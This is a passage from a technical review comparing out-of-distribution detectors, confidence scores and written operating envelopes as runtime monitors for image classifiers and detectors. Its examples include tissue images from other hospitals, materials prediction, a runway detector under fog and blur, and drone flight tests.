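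They also tested the usual split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Under that split, disagreement between dropout runs should be the better signal for new classes, and the average entropy of the runs should be the better signal for familiar images. Average entropy did better on familiar images, but disagreement had no advantage under shift. For new species in the wildlife photographs, a convolutional network's AURC was worse with disagreement (21.8%) than with average entropy (17.5%).

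### Tissue images from other hospitals

FD-Shifts includes one medical dataset, CAMELYON-17, which is used to train and test classifiers that detect tumours in microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The shifted test images come from a hospital whose slides were not in the training set. The diagnosis means the same thing at every hospital, but staining and scanning differ. The table shows AURC for several scores.

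| Network and score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, highest class probability | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| Convolutional, trained to abstain (Deep Gamblers) | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| Transformer, highest class probability | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Transformer, dropout average | 0.005% | 30.4% |

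For each network, the score that did best at the familiar hospitals did worse than the plain probability at the new one. The transformer with dropout had the lowest AURC of the six on familiar slides and the highest on new ones. Part of this reversal must come from the classifiers, since dropout and abstention training change the network's answers as well as its confidence. The results also varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged the convolutional results over ten runs instead of the usual five.

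ConfidNet is an exception to their general finding, because it beat the plain probability at both kinds of hospital. Mahalanobis distance did not, although a distance in feature space should detect a change of staining or scanner. One possible explanation is that the distance did detect the change but rose equally for slides the network classified correctly and slides it got wrong, whereas a low AURC requires a score that separates them.

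A score that a hospital chose by testing it on its own archive could therefore work poorly at neighbouring hospitals. In 2022, Mélanie Bernhardt and colleagues examined failure detection in medical images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* cites their study alongside FD-Shifts as evidence that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily improve error detection.

### Two scores with two thresholds

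If OOD scores help with new classes and the highest class probability helps with everything else, a monitor could use both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes accepting an answer only if the image's OOD score and the answer's confidence both pass their thresholds. An accepted answer counts as an error if it is wrong or if the image is OOD.

The table gives AURC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a transformer on ImageNet. The last two columns combine the highest class probability with a distance score.

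| Test | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis alone | Nearest neighbours alone | Probability and Mahalanobis | Probability and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 20.3% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 36.8% | 46.5% | 34.7% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet, near OOD | 24.1% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet, far OOD | 9.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 7.9% |

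Used alone, the distance scores beat the probability in only one case, with nearest neighbours on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Adding a distance to the probability lowered the AURC by about 20% for far-OOD images on ImageNet, but by 3% or less for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100.

The calculation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, and one of the available pairs sets the OOD threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The combined figures therefore can't be worse than those for the probability alone, and the small gains for near-OOD images are an upper limit on what a user could get by combining the two scores.

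Better training of the classifier reduced the error on near-OOD tests more than a second score did. The SURE+ training recipe, which combines several ways of altering images with averaging of the network's weights, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With the highest class probability as the only score, the AURC fell from 20.2% to 17.3% on near-OOD tests and from 36.8% to 31.4% on far-OOD tests. However, raising accuracy doesn't reliably lower the AURC. CutMix, a recipe that pastes patches of one image into another, raised accuracy slightly to 77.8% but increased the AURC to 25.8% on near-OOD tests and 42.7% on far-OOD tests.

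### Whether a threshold holds on new data

The AURC figures don't depend on a choice of threshold, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* also reports a small test with fixed thresholds. Using ReAct as the OOD score, the researchers chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives the F1 score, where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right and recall is the share of familiar images that the system accepts and gets right.

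| Scores used | Best F1 on the first mixture | Same thresholds on the second | Best possible on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 31.5% | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 31.7% | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 33.2% | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Combining the probability with ReAct was still the best method after the change, but the best confidence threshold for the pair moved from 0.93 to 0.37. With the old thresholds, the pair reached 26.0%, 5.9 points below the 31.9% that was possible. At those thresholds, which are the ones a user would have had, adding ReAct gained only 1.6 points over the probability alone.

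Some of this movement may come from the proportion of OOD images rather than the scores. F1 depends on that proportion, so changing it can shift the best threshold even if every image keeps its score. An operator faces the same difficulty, since nobody knows in advance how often unfamiliar images will arrive. Conformal calibration would keep the false-alarm rate steady here, because the familiar images come from the same source in both mixtures, but it wouldn't control how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

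This result comes from one network and one pair of datasets, but it agrees with what Dang and colleagues found over nine threats, that a threshold works best when engineers have already seen examples of the threat. The materials studies provide less evidence on this point. Jacobs and colleagues set their cutoffs on one part of a dataset and checked them on another, which shows that the cutoffs are fairly stable within a dataset but gives a chemist no evidence that they hold for a new family of compounds.

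### Why the fields differ

Distance looks more useful for materials than for images partly because researchers compare it with different baselines. Schultz and colleagues find that it is nearly always better than no information. Jaeger and colleagues compare it with the classifier's own confidence, which it usually fails to beat. Tetko and colleagues made this tougher kind of comparison in chemistry, and a score based on the models' outputs performed best. Distance might look less impressive in materials science if more studies compared it with the spread of a random forest's predictions.

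The most important real difference is probably how the target changes with the input. Many material properties change gradually with composition, so predictions get worse as the nearest known material gets further away. A class label changes abruptly at a boundary, which can run through the middle of the training data. Suppose two equally common classes have one feature each, normally distributed with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier picks the class with the nearer mean. It is wrong half the time at 0 and only 0.25% of the time at 3, but the training data are about nine times denser at 0. A density score would therefore reject the input at 3 first. The probability of the predicted class is 0.5 at 0 and 0.998 at 3, so a score based on it would correctly reject the input at 0 first.

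This example also explains why the plain probability does well under covariate shift. If more inputs arrive near 3, the labels still follow the same rule and the classifier's confidence there is justified. The advantage disappears for a new class, because the classifier will be just as confident about an unknown object that lands at 3. It also disappears if the network has learned the wrong rule outside its training data.

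Regression errors also vary in size. The straight line fitted to *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.17 in that range, but by 6.2 at *x* = 3. Errors this large are easy to see in any average. A classification is either right or wrong, so a classifier's errors far from the training data look the same as its errors nearby.

The choice of descriptors also affects how closely distance tracks error. Jacobs and colleagues gave most of their models 25 descriptors, selected for their importance to the property, so distance in that space mostly measures differences that affect the property. When Schultz and colleagues increased the number of descriptors for diffusion in metals from 25 or 50 to as many as 1,000, the F1 score for single predictions fell by about 0.09. A classifier can have hundreds or thousands of features, and nobody has checked each one for relevance. Schultz and colleagues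 suggest that their method could work on a network's internal features, but they have not tested it there.

The last explanation is that researchers build the test sets to contain the effect. Holding out whole clusters produces many materials at *d* = 1, where models fail, and many close ones, where they succeed. When Schultz and colleagues used a version of their synthetic data without distinct clusters, leaving out a "cluster" removed only points with close neighbours in the remaining data, and the procedure could no longer find a useful cutoff. Image benchmarks that add many images of unknown classes favour detectors in a similar way. The classifier gets every such image wrong by definition, so any detector of new classes will seem to detect errors. Detectors lose this advantage in the other FD-Shifts tests, where the labels still apply.

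Test design can't fully explain the link between distance and error in materials, though. Askanazi and Grinberg split their data at random, without holding out clusters, and still found that average error rose with distance in 11 of 12 datasets. Those were group averages, so they don't show how well distance would rank single predictions under the same splits.

A runway detector predicts coordinates, so its error is a matter of degree and may well grow steadily as fog thickens. But any score that responds to fog has to come from image features, which may also respond to harmless changes. Engineers with labelled fog images can plot each image's error against its score. If many accurate rectangles have the same scores as inaccurate ones, no threshold on that score will separate them, even if the average error rises smoothly with the score.

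## Whether a detector can replace a stated envelope

Dario and colleagues ran three monitors on one runway detector. One checks the written conditions, one checks image statistics, and one checks the network's own features. They used labelled runway images with artificial fog, so they could count the errors each monitor stopped and the correct answers it rejected. Engineers who want to replace a written envelope with an out-of-distribution detector can therefore compare the two on the same network.

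### Three monitors on one runway detector

The written-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six limits of the approach cone. The written envelope also excludes fog and rain, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor can't check for them.

The image-statistics monitor computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of each image. It rejects the image if any of these numbers falls in a range where the training set has very few examples. Both steps happen before the network runs.

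The feature monitor checks the features, which are numbers that the network computes for each rectangle it draws. Dario and colleagues enclosed the features of correct training detections in boxes, and the monitor rejects a detection whose features fall outside those boxes.

They call only the image-statistics check an OOD monitor. They class anything that uses the network's features or outputs as an error monitor, regardless of its original name. Features depend on both the image and how the network processed it, so an alarm could mean that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has made an error on a familiar one. By this rule, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours in feature space and ensembles are all error monitors, and engineers should judge them by the errors they catch. A boundary drawn from the data alone would have to use the images themselves, or perhaps the features of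 a separate network.

Dario and colleagues also applied the written limits to the training data, keeping only the 64% of the original images that were inside the cone. A detector fitted to the original set would have classified approaches outside the cone as in-distribution. Those approaches could not have been identified as unsuitable from the data alone, because suitability depends on what the tool is for.

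### Results on ordinary test images

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table's first three columns of figures are shares of all images.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
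| Written cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Cone and image statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Cone and features | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would stop errors. The cone and the image statistics did only slightly better. About 102 of the cone's 453 rejections stopped errors. Random rejection would stop about 92, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the difference could easily be chance. The feature monitor stopped about 88 errors where random rejection would stop about 47, so its rejections are clearly correlated with errors.

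Together, the three monitors roughly halved the missed errors but rejected 41% of the images to do so. The error rate among the accepted answers fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, so a pilot relying on an accepted answer would be misled almost as often as before. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

They also conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three monitors that rejected the same shares of images as the real ones, but at random and independently of each other, would stop about 42% of the errors, compared with 48% for the real ones.

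The image statistics added little to the cone. They rejected 18% of the images inside it, and 19.4% of those were errors, compared with 19.6% of all images inside the cone. Random rejection would have done equally well. The high alarm rate probably comes from the new runways, which may differ from the 22 in the training set in brightness or texture without being harder to find.

A defender of written envelopes can fairly reply that the cone loses answers only because about a fifth of the test images came from outside it, and that a crew that kept to the limits would never lose those answers. This fits Dario and colleagues' view that the tool should not receive such images at all. But a crew that followed the rule perfectly would still face an error rate of 19.6%, because in this test the cone was almost no help in predicting where the network fails.

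### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The corruptions don't change the aircraft's position, so the cone can't detect any of them. The table shows some of the results, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Network errors | Rejected by image statistics | Errors then missed | Rejected by features | Errors then missed |
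|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 0% | 21.0% | 32.7% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |

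In several rows, the image statistics removed every error by rejecting all or nearly all images. This is a good result for heavy noise, where the network was wrong on four out of five images. In heavy fog, however, the network was still right on 71% of images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too, losing about 2.4 correct answers for each error it removed.

Dario and colleagues find such losses acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. That may be right for fog, since the written envelope excludes it anyway. But the argument doesn't apply to ordinary images, where the same monitor rejected about 19% of the network's correct answers.

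Medium frosted blur is a more serious problem because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the image-statistics monitor rejected blurred images about as often as ordinary ones (19.4% compared with 19.1%).

The feature monitor did relatively well in fog. Almost half of the answers it rejected in heavy fog were wrong, compared with 29% for random rejection. In heavy noise it did worse than random, since only 36% of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with 82% of all answers. One possible reason is that it examines the features of rectangles the network has drawn, so it may have nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely.

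### Flight tests with written limits and image checks

Written limits tracked errors much better in a set of flight tests at the German Aerospace Center. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. A network searched the camera images for people on the landing site, and the tests used mannequins instead of real people.

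The written ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a permitted area of the airfield. Torens and colleagues chose these limits from the available training data and from engineering judgment. The monitoring system also compared four image statistics, the same ones Dario and colleagues later used, with fixed limits and with the training distribution. A safety switch treated the network's answer as trustworthy only if the flight data and the image both passed.

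The team made twelve flights and deliberately broke the limits on about half, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were real people, and recall is the share of people it found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the written limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

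The drone result probably differs from the runway cone result because the drone flew far outside the limits and because the limits affect the image more directly. At 80 metres, a person covers about a quarter as many pixels as at 40 metres. Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct detections the limits would discard.

On the last flight, the drone kept to the written limits on height, speed and camera angle, but the team had stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on the other flights. The edge measure never rose above 0.01, while the lowest value without tape was 0.1, so a threshold between the two would have caught every taped image.

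This shows that an image check can catch a fault that the flight limits miss. The case was favourable, though, because the team knew the fault in advance and the blur was strong enough to remove almost all the edges. The medium frosted blur in the runway test shows that a weaker fault can pass the same four checks.

### Checking a boundary before deployment

Engineers can read and test a written rule before the first flight. But even a simple rule may depend on other data. The drone's satellite receiver measured height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor had to subtract the ground elevation given by a terrain map. An error in the map would move the limit.

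*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of boundary from the developer's side. This non-binding report comes from a joint project by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops flight software. According to the report, a list of operating parameters is easier to interpret than a learned detector, but it is less powerful, limited to a small number of dimensions and open to human bias.

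Cima and colleagues want developers to estimate how likely an OOD input is to get past the detector. Hodge and colleagues similarly ask for measurable requirements, such as a given false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a "robust" detector. One figure isn't enough, because in the runway results the same monitor rejected 19% of images with medium frosted blur and all images with medium defocus blur. A developer could state a detection rate for each named corruption, but the detector was supposed to make such a list of conditions unnecessary.

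### Explaining an alarm to an operator

A climbing pilot can see an altitude limit approaching. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the aircraft leaves the ODD, so the pilot has time to prepare. In their design, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out an image, and a counter shows how many it has filtered out in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera picture and can look for people without the network's help.

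Detectors can partly meet this objection, because some image statistics are also easy to explain. An alarm that reports "too few edges" might lead a pilot to suspect a dirty lens. An alarm based on a network's internal features gives no such clue, and by Dario and colleagues' reasoning it doesn't show whether the image or the network is at fault. Hodge and colleagues describe explanations for OOD alarms as an active area of research.

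They also warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust a system. In the runway test, the network had correctly handled 79% of the images that the image-statistics monitor rejected. A pilot who checked those alarms against the picture would usually see a rectangle in the right place, and might soon stop checking them.

An explanation is useful only if there is something safe to do next. Cima and colleagues point out that a taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop, but that stopping on a runway may not be safe. Switching back and forth between the network and a fallback can also cause problems, and Torens and colleagues discuss whether the network should be allowed to resume once it has left its ODD. Detectors and written limits both have to address these issues. Written limits on height and speed have an advantage because these usually change gradually, while an image can become unusual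 from one frame to the next.

### What happens after retraining

Retraining the network does not change the approach cone. It also does not change the image-statistics monitor if the training images stay the same, because the monitor does not use the network. The objection that engineers must revalidate a detector after every retraining therefore applies only to detectors that use the network's features or outputs.

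Retraining often adds new data, such as images of darker runways. When the detector's boundary is refitted to the new set, it moves to include those images without anyone rewriting a document. This saves work, but the boundary moves whether or not the network has learned to handle the new images. A written limit changes only when somebody decides to change it, and that person can ask for test results first.

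The written envelope can also become outdated. Hodge and colleagues note that a lasting change in the operating environment, such as a new road layout for a driverless car, can require engineers to retrain both the model and the detector. They would then also have to revise the ODD and the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe.

### Sensor faults and conditions nobody listed

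Hodge and colleagues list faults that can shift a model's inputs, including a blurred camera, a worn mounting that lets a sensor vibrate, and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. Written limits catch some of these. A reading of 70 degrees Fahrenheit taken as Celsius is outside any sensible range for air temperature, but 40 degrees would pass as a hot day. The drone's monitor inferred the camera angle from the aircraft's attitude, so it probably would not detect a camera that had slipped on its mount. An image check might detect it if the view changed enough.

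Cima and colleagues give a mathematical reason why neither kind of boundary can catch every shift in the inputs. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has 786,432 values, and a monitor reduces these to a much shorter list of numbers. If the reduced inputs don't follow the expected distribution, then the original inputs don't either. The reverse doesn't hold, because two very different sets of images can have the same reduced numbers.

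The argument applies to written parameters as well as learned features. Medium frosted blur left all six cone parameters of the runway images unchanged, and the image statistics raised almost no extra alarms. A monitor that tracks more numbers has more chances to detect a change, which is the main reason to prefer learned features for conditions that nobody listed. Cima and colleagues describe a case that few engineers would have thought to exclude in writing. A network classified a traffic cone as a helicopter after training on images of helicopters whose rotors rest on a part shaped like a traffic cone.

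However, learned features may not solve this case. Hodge and colleagues describe a "feature gap", in which two things differ greatly in meaning but hardly at all in the features an algorithm uses. If the network computes similar features for the traffic cone and the helicopter, a detector that uses those features will accept both.

Detectors also flag changes that don't matter. Hodge and colleagues cite the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work equally well under a black ceiling, but a general OOD detector may raise an alarm. They criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" as another word for "unsafe". However, a safety case rests on the stated domain, so it can't show that the robot will be safe outside it, even if the robot would work safely there.

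Written limits can keep out some unlisted conditions indirectly. Torens and colleagues restricted the drone to one airfield, where the background was plain and uniform. They didn't have to list trees, cars and houses, because the drone would not fly over any, but the tool can work only at that airfield.

### Using the two together

A detector can't define the tool's intended use, but a written envelope alone gives no protection against faults such as a taped lens. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring several aspects of a system, and EASA's guidance already asks for both envelope checks and out-of-distribution detection.

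Dario and colleagues propose running the three checks in order. The written check comes first because it needs only flight data, the image check second, and the feature check last because it needs the network's output. They define an OOD input as one that is inside the written envelope but outside the training distribution. The detector therefore no longer has to set the envelope, only find the parts of it that the training data does not cover.

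Engineers disagree about how far to trust an OOD detector. In 2020, Cofer and colleagues described an automatic taxiing system with three checks: satellite and inertial navigation, a conventional vision algorithm, and an OOD detector. They did not rely on the detector to enforce safety. Cima and colleagues want to hold the detector to the same high standard as the network, because any guarantee about the network's performance assumes its inputs come from the right distribution.

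They also argue that a good monitor can't make up for a poor network. If the monitor has to be very complex, they say, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by putting that effort into the network. Even a perfect monitor guarantees only that somebody learns of the failures. The runway detector, for example, would still be wrong on a fifth of ordinary images.

Combining monitors loses many correct answers if any one of them can reject an image. On the ordinary runway images, adding the image statistics to the cone lost 4.1 correct answers for each extra error stopped. Adding the features to the other two lost only 1.6. On this evidence, an engineer who could add only one monitor to the cone in clear weather should choose the feature monitor. It would be a poor choice against noise, where the image statistics were far better.

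But engineers can use a detector without having it reject inputs. Hodge and colleagues note that different alarms can lead to different actions, such as calling an operator or switching to a simpler fallback. Engineers can also run a detector during development to check whether the envelope is in the right place. If it flags 18% of the images inside the cone, they can label those images and count the network's errors. Where the network handles them correctly, they can add the images to the training set, and where it fails because of glare, they can add glare to the written conditions.
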